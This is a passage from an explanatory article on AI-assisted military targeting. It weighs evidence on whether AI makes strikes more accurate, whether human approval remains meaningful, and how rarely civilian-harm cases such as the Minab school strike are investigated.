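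Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA argued that when AI compresses the steps leading to a strike, it becomes hard to establish afterwards whether a person exercised any real judgement. A log might record the same click whether an analyst studied an image for ten minutes or barely glanced at it.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. Chapa would instead ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. These questions apply to an analyst's software as much as to a weapon. Chapa also called for more AI education throughout the military and specialised training for people who work on targeting.

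The Pentagon says that people make the decisions. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help select targets in Iran but insisted that humans approved the strikes. This position is consistent with the 2023 directive, which requires appropriate human judgement over weapons, although the 2026 strategy puts more emphasis on speed.

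Cooper's statement answers the charge that a machine chose to attack on its own, which was not Mysyshyn's complaint. Cooper's description fits both a person who investigates a target thoroughly and one who approves it without enough time or information to reject it.

### Whether AI makes strikes more accurate

The people who build and use these systems have a serious case for them. The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board's task force counted at least eight clear successes. Crews without automation would probably have been too slow. The guidance on Ukrainian drones makes them much more likely to hit the chosen vehicle, and a drone that stays on course may be less dangerous to people nearby.

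Human judgement has also failed badly without AI. In August 2021, American forces watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, decided that its driver, an aid worker, was a terrorist, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. One of Abraham's sources said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

Software might have prevented the Minab strike. Semafor describes computer vision tools that look for changes between satellite images. Such a tool could have flagged the new fence and entrances and sent the target back to an analyst. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses proposed similar uses in 2022, such as alerting a crew when civilians enter the target area. These are plausible proposals rather than evidence that AI has saved lives.

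Few direct comparisons of human and software accuracy exist. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's figure was about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The technology has changed quickly since those figures were produced, and current software may well beat people at this task. Even then, recognising a tank would be much easier than recognising that a building had become a school. A force that used the software's speed to attack ten times as many targets could also kill more civilians even if its error rate fell.

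### One investigation from 13,629 munitions

In May, Cooper told senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions used in Iran, according to The Intercept (2026). That ratio, about 0.007 per cent, counts investigations, so it does not show how often the munitions harmed civilians. An official told The Intercept that hundreds of cases from Iran were waiting, and another said that Central Command's team for civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

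The cases that receive a thorough inquiry are also unusual. The Tornado belonged to an ally, Flight 655 was a scheduled airliner, and Minab's victims were schoolchildren whose deaths made news around the world. The death of a farmer beside a tractor is much less likely to lead to a board of inquiry. Investigators also don't normally study the strikes that an alert analyst stopped, so accident reports alone can't show how often human review works.

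The inquiries can still show how operators' understanding fails. The Patriot crew had never learned to recognise the system's false alarms, and the Vincennes crew misread correct data. To find out how often such failures happen, an armed force would have to take a random sample of approved and rejected targets, including ones nobody had complained about, and establish what was really there. It would also need records of what the reviewer saw and how long the reviewer looked at it.
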